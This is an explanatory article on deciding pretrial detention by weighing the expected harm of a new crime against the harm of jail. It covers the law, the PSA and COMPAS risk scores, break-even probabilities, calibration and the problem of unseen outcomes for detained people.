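# Using risk scores to decide pretrial detention by weighing costs and benefits

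## Pretrial detention and risk scores

Pretrial detention is the jailing of people who have been charged with a crime but not convicted. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused will wait for trial in jail. The wait may last days or many months, and the law presumes the accused innocent throughout. Courts justify detention on the grounds that the accused might otherwise miss the trial or commit a new crime before it. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, a number or category computed from the person's record and case, which estimates how likely those outcomes are. A cost-benefit rule for detention uses that estimate to compare the harm of the crimes that jailing the person would probably prevent with the harm that the jailing causes.

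Zeng (2026), in *Jail Inmates in 2024*, the latest official count, found 450,700 unconvicted people in local jails at midyear 2024. They made up 68% of the jail population, up from 59% ten years earlier, though some were held for reasons other than awaiting trial. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner 2026), a survey from an advocacy group, estimated that 426,000 people were in local jails before trial, or 465,000 when federal detention, youth facilities and jails in Indian country are included. Local jails recorded 7.9 million admissions in the year to June 2024, far more than the number of people held on any one day. The average stay was 31 days, but that figure covers people serving short sentences as well as people awaiting trial.

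### From arrest to release or jail

The judge usually decides whether to detain the accused at a short hearing called the first appearance, before the charge has been tested at a trial. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the information the judge had in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they ran a field trial of a risk score. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the accused had lived in the area and whether they had a job and family there. The prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the criminal record.

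Most defendants go through state courts, whose rules vary, but the federal statute shows the range of choices clearly. Under the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a judge starts from release on the person's own recognizance, which is a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, under which the person owes money only if they break the promise. If that would not reasonably assure the person's return, or would endanger someone, the judge must add the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure return and safety. These can include a curfew, regular reporting to an agency, drug treatment, a ban on firearms, or an order to stay away from the alleged victim. The judge may order detention only after a hearing, and only on finding that no combination of conditions will reasonably assure both the person's appearance and the safety of others. At the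 hearing, the accused has a right to a lawyer and may testify and cross-examine witnesses. For some charges, including serious drug offences, the judge presumes that no conditions will be enough, and the accused has to rebut that presumption.

Money bail is a sum that the accused must deposit or pledge to leave jail, and that the court may keep if the person does not return to court. In many places a commercial bondsman will put up the sum for a fee, often 10% of it, which the accused never gets back. In the Dane County data, the judge required only a signature in about three quarters of cases and cash in the rest.

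A cash bond lets a person with savings go home but in effect detains a person without them. The judge has not found that this person is dangerous or likely to flee, and may even have expected them to pay and be released. Nam-Sonenstein (2024) put the median yearly income of people in jail on bail they could not afford at under $20,000 before they were jailed, against $41,610 for comparable people outside. The median bail for a felony was $10,000, which is more than half a year's income for the jailed group, and a bondsman's $1,000 fee was more than half a month's. These figures are rough, since the bail amount dates from 2009. The government halted its national data series on felony cases that year because of concerns about cost and representativeness, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Pretrial Reporting Program, Final Report* (2019).

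It is hard to establish how many detentions happen this way. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson think that a significant number may be unintended results of bail that the accused could not pay. Federal law forbids a judge to impose a financial condition that results in detention, and some states have restricted or abolished cash bail. Reformers want courts to decide openly whom to detain and to release everyone else on suitable conditions, and many have turned to risk scores for help. But to decide openly, courts need to state a standard for detention, which the money system had allowed them to avoid.

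### What the law weighs

Courts consider two risks, failure to appear and new crime. Failure to appear includes mixing up the court date as well as fleeing the country. State laws treat the two risks differently. Imai and colleagues note that Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both, while New York's statute focuses on failure to appear. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1966 barred judges from considering danger to the community unless the case carried a possible death sentence. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 let them detain people because of that danger. In practice, according to Stevenson and Mayson, the risk of crime is now the main concern for both courts and the public, and the cost-benefit argument is also mostly about crime.

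The constitutional basis for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Federal prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family, with racketeering offences that included conspiracy to commit murder. The trial court detained both men as dangerous. An appeals court struck down that part of the 1984 Act, reasoning that criminal law holds people to account for what they have done, not for what they are expected to do. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three.

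The Court first found that detention under the Act was regulation, not punishment, because Congress meant it to prevent danger and it was not excessive for that purpose. Detention applied only to serious charges, the accused got a prompt hearing, and other law limited the wait for trial. Because detention was regulation, the Court could then weigh public safety against the accused person's liberty. It held that safety "can, in appropriate circumstances, outweigh an individual's liberty interest". Those circumstances exist when the government proves by clear and convincing evidence that the person presents "an identified and articulable threat" to an individual or the community.

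The U.S. Supreme Court did not say how large a threat justifies detention. It did not have to, because Salerno and Cafaro had challenged the Act as a whole, so the government could win by showing that it was valid for at least some defendants, and an alleged Mafia boss was an easy example. The standard of proof does not answer the question either. "Clear and convincing" describes how firmly the evidence must support a finding, not how much danger the finding must show. A judge could be convinced that a person has a 5% chance of committing a robbery before trial and still not know whether 5% is enough to detain them. In a footnote, the Court also declined to say when detention becomes so long that it turns into punishment.

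Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought the Court should not have done this balancing. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit a lot of violent crime, much of it at night, and putting the unemployed under a dusk-to-dawn curfew. Under the majority's logic, this curfew would also count as regulation because its purpose would be prevention, not punishment. Better risk estimates would not satisfy anyone who shares Marshall's view, because they object to jailing people for predicted acts at all. A cost-benefit rule cannot answer that objection. It is meant for legal systems that already detain people on predictions, and it shows what their own justification for doing so implies.

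Stevenson and Mayson take the word "outweigh" in the case at face value and derive two requirements from the law. First, detention must prevent more harm than it causes. Second, because detention before trial may not be punishment, the harm to the detained person must count in full, with no discount for probable guilt. The second requirement is more contentious. Stevenson and Mayson concede that many people feel an accused person has a weaker claim to concern than a possible victim, and that in some cases, such as a credible threat against a particular person, it can seem unjust to give the two equal weight. The Court never described its balance as a sum of costs and benefits. Still, a judge who claims to weigh safety against liberty has to give each some weight, even if the weights are never stated.

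### What a risk score contains

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used pretrial risk score whose workings are public. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed it, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the researchers began with records of 1,515,051 cases. They kept the 746,525 in which the accused had been free for at least part of the time before trial, since only those people could miss court or get into new trouble outside. They then searched 960 possible risk factors for the strongest predictors and chose nine.

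*How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes guidance on the tool, lists its nine inputs. One is the person's age at arrest. Two concern the present case: whether the charge is violent, and whether another charge was already pending. The other six concern the person's past: misdemeanour convictions, felony convictions, violent convictions, a missed court date in the last two years, an older missed court date, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The tool does not use race, sex, employment, housing or family ties, though a defence lawyer may raise the last three at the hearing.

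Each factor carries a fixed number of points, and different factors count towards different outcomes:

| Outcome | What counts | Factors behind it | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | A missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar | A pending charge, any prior conviction, recent and older missed court dates | A score from 1 to 6 |
| New criminal arrest | Any arrest while on release, including a citation or summons | Age, a pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, a recent missed court date, an earlier sentence to incarceration | A score from 1 to 6 |
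| New violent criminal arrest | An arrest for a violent offence while on release | A violent current charge (with a separate entry for people aged 20 or younger), a pending charge, any prior conviction, prior violent convictions | A flag, present or absent |

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires courts using the PSA to report its three results separately and forbids merging them into one number. This matters for a cost-benefit calculation because a missed hearing, a shoplifting arrest and a stabbing do very different amounts of harm. Even so, the score for new criminal activity is a blunt measure, since it counts a summons for a minor offence the same as an arrest for burglary. In the Dane County data, about 28% of cases involved some new criminal activity, and only about 6% involved new violent criminal activity.

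On the scale from 1 to 6, a 4 means more risk than a 3, but a court can't tell from the band alone whether the chance of arrest is 15% or 40%. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that in Fulton County, Georgia, each extra point on the new-arrest score was associated with a 51% increase in the odds of a new arrest, and each extra point on the scale behind the violence flag with a 63% increase in the odds of a new violent arrest. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 51% increase in the odds raises a 10% chance of arrest to about 14%. The score does sort people by risk, but a court needs local outcome data to turn a band into a percentage.

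COMPAS, the other score often discussed in this literature, is a commercial product. Researchers know it mainly through a dataset from Broward County, Florida, which became the centre of a dispute over racial bias. NAPSA, the professional association for pretrial agencies, recommends transparent, non-profit tools instead, and cites a complaint that the owner of COMPAS refuses to share the tool's factors and weights. A defendant cannot check a COMPAS score the way they can check a PSA score, by going through nine facts and a table of points.

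### A prediction is not a decision

Neither score determines who should go to jail. For the PSA, local officials match scores to conditions of release in a separate document, the Release Conditions Matrix. Dane County used a similar framework, which combined the three PSA results with other considerations to produce a recommendation that the judge could follow, change or ignore. Two counties that both read the score correctly could still write different matrices, and so treat identical people differently, because they disagree about how much risk the public should bear or how bad jail is.

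A label like "high risk" compares a defendant with other defendants, but it is easy to mistake for a conclusion about whether to detain them. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. That may well be many times the rate in the lowest-risk group, and a judge deciding whom to worry about most would find the ranking useful. But if a court jailed everyone in the top group for a month, it would have to jail forty people, thirty-nine of whom would not have been arrested for violence in that month, to prevent one violent arrest.

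Some people will think forty months of jail is clearly too much to prevent one violent offence. Others will first want to know whether the offence was a shove or a shooting, and whether the forty people detained would have lost their jobs or homes while in jail. A more accurate score would change the number forty, but it could not show whether the detention was justified. To decide that, a court has to settle how likely and how serious a crime must be to justify a given number of days in jail.

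## The decision rule and its break-even probability

A court needs three quantities to compare the harm of a possible crime with the harm of jail. Let p be the chance that the accused will commit a new crime if released. Let V be the total harm of that crime to the victim and everyone else. Let D be the harm of detention to the accused, the family and the public. Suppose for now that the accused would commit at most one crime, and that jail would reliably prevent it.

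If the judge releases the person, a crime costing V happens with probability p, so the expected cost is p times V. If the judge detains the person, the cost is D. Detention therefore does less harm than release when

**pV > D, or equivalently p > D/V.**

The break-even probability is D/V. Because only the ratio matters, a court could apply the rule without dollar figures, as long as it could say how many times worse the crime is than the detention. If the crime is ten times worse, the break-even probability is 10%. If the detention is worse than the crime, the ratio is above 100%, and the rule cannot justify detention even when the crime is certain to happen.

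Wheeler works through an example in the blog post *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*. A risk score gives someone a 30% chance of committing a crime in the next three months, and the average crime costs society $10,000, so release has an expected cost of $3,000. Detention costs $200 at the start and $50 a day, or $4,700 over 90 days. Release is cheaper by $1,700, and the break-even probability is 47% ($4,700 / $10,000).

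That holds even though, as Wheeler points out, 30% may be a high risk compared with other defendants. But the $4,700 covers only the cost of custody, not what the accused loses. Adding $2,000 in lost wages alone would raise the break-even probability to 67%.

### Measuring detention in crimes

The same rule appears without any money in Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They score a detention policy by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a constant c for each person it detains:

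**utility = E[Y × d] − c × E[d].**

Here d is 1 if the court detains a person and 0 if not, Y is 1 if that person would commit a violent crime if released and 0 if not, and E is the average over all defendants. Detaining someone with risk p adds p to the first term and c to the second, so detention is worthwhile only when p exceeds c.

They describe c as "the cost of detention in units of crime prevented", which is the same as D/V. In Wheeler's example c is 0.47, so 90 days in jail is about half as bad as the crime, and a court should jail at most about two people to prevent one crime. Someone who approves of jailing forty people for a month to prevent one arrest for a violent crime accepts a c of 0.025 or less.

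Using a single constant assumes that all violent crimes have the same cost and that all detentions have the same cost. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that their formal results would largely hold without these assumptions, but that costs for each individual are often hard to estimate. They call their measure "immediate" utility because it leaves out a policy's long-term effects.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that each value of c corresponds to one best share of defendants to detain, and that the least risky defendant detained has a risk of exactly c. Anyone who sets a quota for the jail, or a ceiling on crime by released defendants, has therefore also chosen a value of c, even if they never state it.

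Wheeler illustrates such a ceiling on expected crimes with five people whose risks are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the court releases them all, it should expect 1.5 crimes. With a break-even probability of 47%, it would detain only the first person, leaving 1.0 expected crimes. If officials will accept no more than 0.6, the court must also detain the second person. Officials are then treating a detention as costing at most 40% as much as a crime, so if a detention costs $4,700, they are valuing a crime at $11,750 or more.

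Wheeler thinks officials might reasonably choose a threshold this way, because the public may find the total number of extra crimes unacceptable even when the calculation for each person favours release. But if V and D are right, the total gives no further reason to detain people, because when releasing each person does less harm than jailing them, releasing all of them does too. An official who objects to the total should say which of the two values is wrong.

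### Several crimes, missed hearings and later offending

With several types of crime, the court multiplies each probability by the cost of that crime and adds up the results:

**detain if p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … > D.**

Suppose one defendant has a 28% chance of committing a crime costing $2,000 and a 2% chance of committing one costing $122,000. The expected cost is $560 plus $2,440, or $3,000, the same as in Wheeler's example. A second defendant has a 25% chance of committing the minor crime and a 5% chance of committing the serious one. Both have an overall risk of 30%, but the second defendant's expected cost is $6,600, so detention at $4,700 is now cheaper than release. A single score for "any new arrest" would not distinguish these two people. If someone might commit the same crime more than once, the expected number of crimes replaces the probability.

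The cost of detention also varies between defendants, since only some have a job or children at home. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) sets out a formal framework in which both costs and benefits differ between defendants, and concludes that courts can leave society worse off by detaining on risk alone.

The court accounts for a missed court date in the same way, adding qF to the expected cost of release, where q is the chance of a failure to appear and F is its cost. F might be the cost of a wasted hearing or, if the accused has fled abroad, the loss of the whole prosecution. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a value of $518 for avoiding a failure to appear, taken from an earlier cost-benefit study. At that value, even a certain failure to appear would add only about a ninth of the cost of Wheeler's 90 days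 of detention, so the risk of a missed hearing could tip a close case but could not by itself justify three months in jail.

Researchers can also work backward from judges' decisions to infer how they weigh this trade-off. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) uses magistrates' bail decisions and each defendant's estimated chance of missing court to estimate how bad each magistrate thinks it is for a defendant to be unable to pay bail, compared with failing to appear.

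Detention may also change what people do after their case ends. If someone loses a job or a home while in jail, they may be more likely to offend later, though the experience could also deter them. Let d now stand for this later-crime effect: the change in the expected number of later crimes that detention causes. If later crimes also cost V, the full cost of detention is D + dV, and the court should detain only if

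**p > D/V + d.**

If detention adds five later crimes for every hundred people detained, the break-even probability in Wheeler's example rises from 47% to 52%. The effect matters much more for serious crimes. If the crime costs $100,000, the same effect more than doubles the break-even probability, from 4.7% to 9.7%. A court that would jail people on small risks of serious harm therefore needs a good estimate of d. If later crimes have a different cost, W, the last term becomes dW/V. If detention deters later crime, d is negative and the break-even probability falls.

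### How the wait for trial changes both sides

A longer wait for trial gives a released person more time to reoffend and keeps a detained person in jail longer. The table extends Wheeler's example to other waits, assuming the daily risk stays constant at the level that produces a 30% risk over 90 days.

| Wait for trial | Chance of reoffence | Expected cost of release | Cost of detention | Break-even probability |
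|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11% | $1,100 | $1,700 | 17% |
| 90 days | 30% | $3,000 | $4,700 | 47% |
| 180 days | 51% | $5,100 | $9,200 | 92% |

Release is the better choice in every row, because the risk from release and the cost of jail both grow with the wait for trial. But either choice does much less harm when the trial comes sooner. Wheeler suggests that a shorter wait might satisfy both people who think courts release too many defendants and people who think they jail too many.

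The length of the wait for trial can change the decision when the harm from detention does not build up evenly. If the accused loses a job in the first week, much of that harm comes at once, while the crime that detention prevents adds up day by day. A short detention is then harder to justify than a long one with the same daily risk of crime.

The probability and the cost must also cover the same period. In the table, the 51% risk is for six months of freedom and the 47% break-even probability is for three months of jail, so the first being higher than the second does not justify detention. Research data can lead to the same mistake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues and Babii and colleagues both used Florida records that show whether people had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. At a constant daily risk, a 30% chance over two years is only about a 4% chance over 90 days.

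### The four possible outcomes

The rule so far charges the cost of detention for everyone in jail, including people who would have reoffended. Setting out the four possible outcomes makes that assumption visible. Here they are with Wheeler's figures:

| | Would reoffend if released | Would not reoffend if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Detain** | True positive: $4,700 | False positive: $4,700 |
| **Release** | False negative: $10,000 | True negative: $0 |

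Babii and colleagues give the threshold for any table of this kind. Let TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the losses in the four cells. Detention has an expected loss of p × TP + (1 − p) × FP, and release has an expected loss of p × FN + (1 − p) × TN. Detention is better when p is greater than

**(FP − TN) / [(FN − TP) + (FP − TN)].**

The numerator is the extra loss from wrongly detaining someone instead of rightly releasing them. The denominator is that loss plus the extra loss from wrongly releasing someone instead of rightly detaining them. With the figures above, the threshold is 4,700 / (5,300 + 4,700), or 47%, the same as D/V. The formula works only if each mistake costs more than the right decision about the same person, which here means the crime must cost more than the detention.

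If both mistakes are equally bad and correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is 50%. An analyst who classifies defendants to minimize mistakes has therefore made the value judgement, perhaps without noticing, that jailing a harmless person is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Babii and colleagues show that analysts can avoid this by training a prediction model on past cases weighted by how bad a mistake would be.

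An analyst can easily count a crime twice in such a table. Suppose the analyst assigns a $10,000 cost to releasing someone who reoffends, and also a $10,000 benefit to detaining that person and preventing the crime. The threshold falls to 4,700/20,000, or 23.5%, even though the estimated harm of the crime hasn't changed. In their pretrial application, Babii and colleagues assign detention a cost of $347 a day in both "detain" cells. They count the cost of crimes by released people, but they also credit detention with a benefit for the crimes it avoids, scaled down to a twentieth "to balance the costs". They may therefore count some of the same harm twice, and the scaling factor also affects the threshold.

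### Whether to count harm to people who would have reoffended

Some people would put a zero in the true-positive cell because they think it is right to jail someone who would otherwise have committed a crime, and that only the detention of harmless people should count as a cost. This changes the threshold from D/V to D/(V + D), which lowers it to 32% (4,700/14,700) in Wheeler's example. A defendant with a 40% risk would then be detained instead of released.

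The two thresholds differ most when the crime and the detention do similar amounts of harm. For a $100,000 crime, counting the harm of detention for everyone detained gives a threshold of 4.7%, and counting it only for false positives gives 4.5%, so the choice hardly matters. For a $2,000 crime, counting it for everyone rules out detention altogether, because jail does more harm than the crime. Counting it only for false positives would allow detention at any risk above 70%.

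Wheeler rejects a milder proposal, which counts the basic cost of custody for everyone but counts lost wages, lost jobs and damaged health only for false positives. Wheeler's reason is that people who would have reoffended suffer those losses too: "Whether you think people deserve the harm does not make it go away." The argument is even stronger against setting the true-positive cell to zero, because the county pays for the jail bed whatever the accused would have done outside, and the family loses a parent or a wage either way. So there is at most a case for discounting the part of D that falls on the accused, not all of D.

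The best argument for that discount is an analogy with self-defence. If either an attacker or the victim must suffer, most people think it fairer that the attacker should, and they would accept more harm to the attacker than to a bystander. Someone who would commit a robbery if released could seem to have a similarly weak claim to be spared harm. A court persuaded by this could still count part of the detention cost for people who would have reoffended. If it counted a share w of that cost, the threshold would be D/(V + (1 − w)D), which is 38% in Wheeler's example when w is one half.

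But a judge deciding on detention does not face a known attacker. If the court counts only false positives, it detains when pV exceeds (1 − p)D, which means it counts 90% of the harm of jailing a person with a 10% risk, and 60% for a person with a 40% risk. Among ten people with a 40% risk, that is the same as counting the harm in full for the six who would have stayed out of trouble and ignoring it for the other four. Someone could defend the discount on that ground, but those four have not yet done anything, and the court cannot tell them from the six.

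The discount is also hard to confine to defendants. If a person's liberty counts for less because of a crime they would commit, the same should be true of someone just as dangerous whom the police have never arrested. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson finds no clear moral distinction between these two people. A court also cannot justify the discount by the defendant's probable guilt of the present charge, at least on Stevenson and Mayson's reading of the ban on punishment before trial. The better default is to count the harm to the defendant in full and require anyone who wants a discount to state its size.

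In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) study rules that score a decision partly by what would have happened under the alternative, such as a rule that penalises only needless detention. They prove that when the judge has two options and the penalties for the different possible outcomes add up, an ordinary rule, based only on what did happen, always leads to the same decisions. To get the ordinary rule here, we add D to the cost of both options whenever the person would have reoffended, which leaves the difference between the options unchanged. Detention then costs D for everyone, and releasing a person who reoffends costs V + D. So a court that ignores the harm to would-be reoffenders is acting as if the $10,000 crime cost $14,700, and the extra $4,700 does not correspond to any harm to a victim.

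Wheeler also objects on practical grounds to using false positives as a policy target, because officials cannot check how many their policy produces. Once the court has jailed someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released.

### When supervision is also an option

Judges can often release a defendant under supervision, which adds a third option. Suppose a defendant has a 60% chance of committing Wheeler's $10,000 crime within 90 days. Release has an expected cost of $6,000 and detention costs $4,700, so a court choosing between those two would detain the defendant. But if supervision costs $1,000 and cuts the risk to 30%, its total expected cost is $4,000, the lowest of the three. The 47% break-even probability applies only to the choice between detention and release without conditions. With supervision available, detention is worthwhile here only if the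 risk under supervision is above 37%.

The third option also complicates the argument about needless detention. A court might want to count it as an extra harm to jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble under supervision. With two options, the court could account for needless detention by raising the cost of the crime. Koch and Imai show that this generally doesn't work with three options. Even the comparison between jail and unconditional release then depends on how the person would have behaved under supervision.

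The court therefore needs a separate estimate of the risk under each option. Koch and Imai show that past cases can provide these estimates if the records include everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's later behaviour, and if judges sometimes chose each option for similar people. Even then, the data are not enough to apply some rules, such as one that adds a penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. The court would have to know how often the same person would reoffend when free but not when supervised, and no one is ever both free and supervised during the same wait for trial. The court could calculate this from the separate risks only by assuming that supervision never causes a crime that would not otherwise have happened.

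## Getting a probability the rule can use

To compare pV with D, a court needs p to be the chance of a particular harm among people like the defendant, over the time the defendant would otherwise spend in jail. Risk scores rarely come in that form, so someone has to choose an outcome and a period, convert the score to a percentage, and decide what to assume about people who stayed in jail and so had no chance to reoffend. Each choice can change p severalfold.

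### Which outcome to count

In *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) followed 15,134 felony defendants released before trial in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. While their cases were open, 18% were charged with a new crime, 5% with a violent crime and 3% with a violent felony. Only one in a thousand was charged with a new first-degree felony, the most serious kind. A court that multiplied the 18% by the cost of a violent felony would overstate the expected harm of release about sixfold.

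The remedy is to estimate a separate probability for each type of crime, but a court can divide crimes only so finely. Only 15 people in the New Mexico dataset had a new first-degree felony charge, so an estimate for one score band would rest on two or three cases. Local data can usually support only broad groups, such as violent felonies and everything else.

Even studies that use the same label, "new criminal activity", can measure different outcomes. Moore and colleagues count it when prosecutors file a charge. For Multnomah County, Oregon, *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) counts only a new booking into jail. For a Utah trial of the PSA, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) counts any arrest or citation for an offence that can carry jail time. The same behaviour would therefore produce different rates in the three places.

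All of these outcomes are imperfect measures of crime. Victim surveys that Moore and colleagues cite suggest that the police learn of 52% of aggravated assaults, 47% of robberies and 34% of rapes and sexual assaults, and many reports never lead to an arrest. The police also arrest some innocent people. Moore and colleagues cite a Los Angeles study which found that fewer than a third of pretrial rearrests led to a conviction, though some of those cases were still pending. A dropped case doesn't prove innocence, so the share of mistaken arrests is unknown.

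An analyst can correct for both errors by multiplying the charges per person by the share of charges that are right, then dividing by the share of crimes that lead to a charge. Suppose that 100 released people receive three robbery charges. If 80% of the charges are right and 40% of robberies lead to one, the group committed about six robberies. If only half the charges are right and 60% of robberies lead to one, the group committed 2.5. The correction can raise or lower the count, and it gives an expected number of crimes rather than the share of people who commit one, because one person may commit several. Moore and colleagues had no data for this correction and used charges "with misgivings".

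### How long the probability covers

The developers of COMPAS built its recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). To compare such a risk with 30 days in jail, a court first has to convert it to a 30-day risk. If the daily risk is constant, a probability P over T days converts to a probability over t days as

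**p = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T).**

A 40% risk over two years becomes a 2.1% risk over 30 days. In Wheeler's example, the crime costs $10,000 and 30 days of detention cost $1,700, so the expected cost of release is about $210, less than the cost of detention. A court that used the 40% figure would calculate an expected cost of $4,000 and wrongly detain the person.

There is evidence against the assumption that daily risk is constant. PPIC, a California research institute, found that before emergency bail orders changed the state's system, 14.6% of people arrested there had a new arrest within 30 days. At a constant rate, about 98% of them would have a new arrest within two years. In the Utah trial, the two-year figure was at most 24% for every combination of score recommendation and judge's decision. The populations differ, but the gap is too large for a constant rate to be plausible. One likely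 reason for the gap is that the most frequent offenders are arrested early, so the people still free are less risky.

If a quarter of the two-year arrests came in the first 30 days, the 40% two-year risk would become a 30-day risk of 10%, not 2.1%. The expected cost of release would then be $1,000, which is nearly five times the earlier figure but still below the cost of detention.

Local studies of the PSA usually follow people until their cases end, which is closer to what the rule needs, but that period varies too. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied two other New Mexico districts, where released people were free for 114 days on average. About 40% of those with the top score for new criminal activity had a new arrest or charge, which is about 13% over 30 days if the rate is constant. A court with dated arrest records can avoid this conversion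 by counting how many people had a new arrest within 30, 60 and 90 days of release.

### From a score to a percentage

A score is calibrated if the outcome happens about as often as the stated probability, so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk of a new arrest have one. A PSA band doesn't come with a percentage, so a court has to assign one from local outcomes before it can check calibration. The percentages below, reported by Severson and colleagues and by Lovins and Magnuson, are the shares of released people with new criminal activity at each PSA score.

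| PSA score for new criminal activity | Two New Mexico districts | Multnomah County, Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 28% | 26% |
| 5 | 34% | 30% |
| 6 | 40% | 32% |

In Bernalillo County, the figure for a score of 6 was 29%. With a break-even probability of 35%, a court would detain a person with a 6 in the two New Mexico districts and release the same person in the other two places. Some of the difference comes from how each study counted new crime, and some probably comes from policing and how long cases last.

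Studies that call a score "valid" have often checked only its ranking. *The Public Safety Assessment* (Center for Effective Public Policy, 2021) calls the PSA a valid predictor in several places because people with higher scores succeeded less often on release. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The new-crime score had an AUC of 0.68 in the two New Mexico districts and 0.66 in Multnomah County.

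A good AUC is not evidence that a tool's percentages are right. Suppose a tool predicts risks of 40%, 60% and 80% for three groups whose true risks are 4%, 6% and 8%. It ranks the groups correctly, and dividing every prediction by ten would correct the percentages without changing the AUC. But a court using the original predictions would detain far too many people.

A flag with a poor AUC can also provide a usable probability. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, against 5.8% of people without it. The flag's AUC was 0.524, and the county doesn't show the flag to judges. The AUC is low largely because only 7% of people had the flag, so it missed about nine in ten of those who later had a violent arrest. A court could still use 10% in the rule as an estimate for people with the flag. The estimate is rough because it rests on about 49 flagged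 people who had a new violent arrest, and the true rate could be from about 7% to 13%.

To check calibration locally, an analyst takes past defendants who were released, groups them by score, calculates what share of each group had the chosen outcome within the chosen period, and compares that share with the percentage the court has been using. The cases should be newer than those used to produce the percentage. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that each extra point mostly brought a similar rise in new crime. That helps a court interpolate between bands, but the court still needs the actual rates. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools regularly, as *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) explains.

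The records may not be good enough. Severson and colleagues could use only 10,872 of their initial 53,268 cases, mainly because jail release logs in other districts were missing or unreliable. They meant to limit their final sample to released people, but only 83% of the people in it are recorded as released. If the rest never left jail, the overall rate of new crime among those who were free was about 24%, not the 20% they report.

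A percentage from such a check describes a group, and Lovins and Magnuson warn that the PSA does not give the actual probability for a single person. The group's rate is a sensible starting point when the judge knows nothing else important about the defendant, but sometimes the judge knows more. Moore and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has boasted of planning to kill a witness, which none of the nine PSA factors would capture. They also recommend giving judges local percentages for each type of crime instead of labels such as "5" or "Orange".

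### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

All these rates come from people whom judges released. This is the problem of selective labels, and it can be large. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research summarises a study of 6,437 jail bookings in Pierce County, Washington, where 36% of the people stayed in jail. Suppose that 100 people have the same score, and that judges detain 36 and release 64, as in Pierce County. Of the 64, 16 reoffend, which is 25%. The risk for all 100 depends on what the other 36 would have done:

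| Assumption about the 36 people in jail | Would have reoffended | Risk for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None would have reoffended | 0 | 16% |
| They were as risky as the released people | 9 | 25% |
| They were twice as risky | 18 | 34% |
| All would have reoffended | 36 | 52% |

The court's records are the same in every row, so they can't be used to tell which row is right. If judges noticed threats or other warning signs that the score leaves out, the third row may be more accurate than the second. A legislature deciding whether to jail more of the people whom judges now release needs the 25% figure, but a court choosing a rule for everyone arrested needs the risk for all 100.

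Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much such assumptions matter. They trained models to predict failure to appear from 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases. People in jail nearly always come to court because the jail brings them, so their records show an appearance whatever they would have done if free. Steging and Zbiegień treated these outcomes as unknown, including those of people who had not paid their bail, and handled them in five ways:

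| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome, usually an appearance | People in jail would have come to court if released |
| Change the outcome to a failure to appear | People in jail would have missed court if released |
| Drop the cases | Judges' choices were unrelated to risk |
| Drop the cases, but give more weight to released people who resemble those in jail | The data include everything that affected release, and people of every kind had some chance of it |
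| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity captures what matters |

The choice of treatment changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did, although dropping the cases and reweighting the remainder gave almost identical predictions. Comparing accuracy could not show which treatment was best, because the correlation between prediction and outcome was only about 0.10 to 0.11 under every treatment on the cases with known outcomes, and the other cases had no true outcome to check against.

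Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two treatments as lower and upper bounds, which are 16% and 52% in the example above. If the break-even probability falls outside these bounds, at 10% or 60% for example, the unseen outcomes cannot change the decision. At 30% they can, and the court should know that its answer depends on an assumption about them. The study covers only missed court dates, so the effect on predictions of new crime could be larger or smaller.

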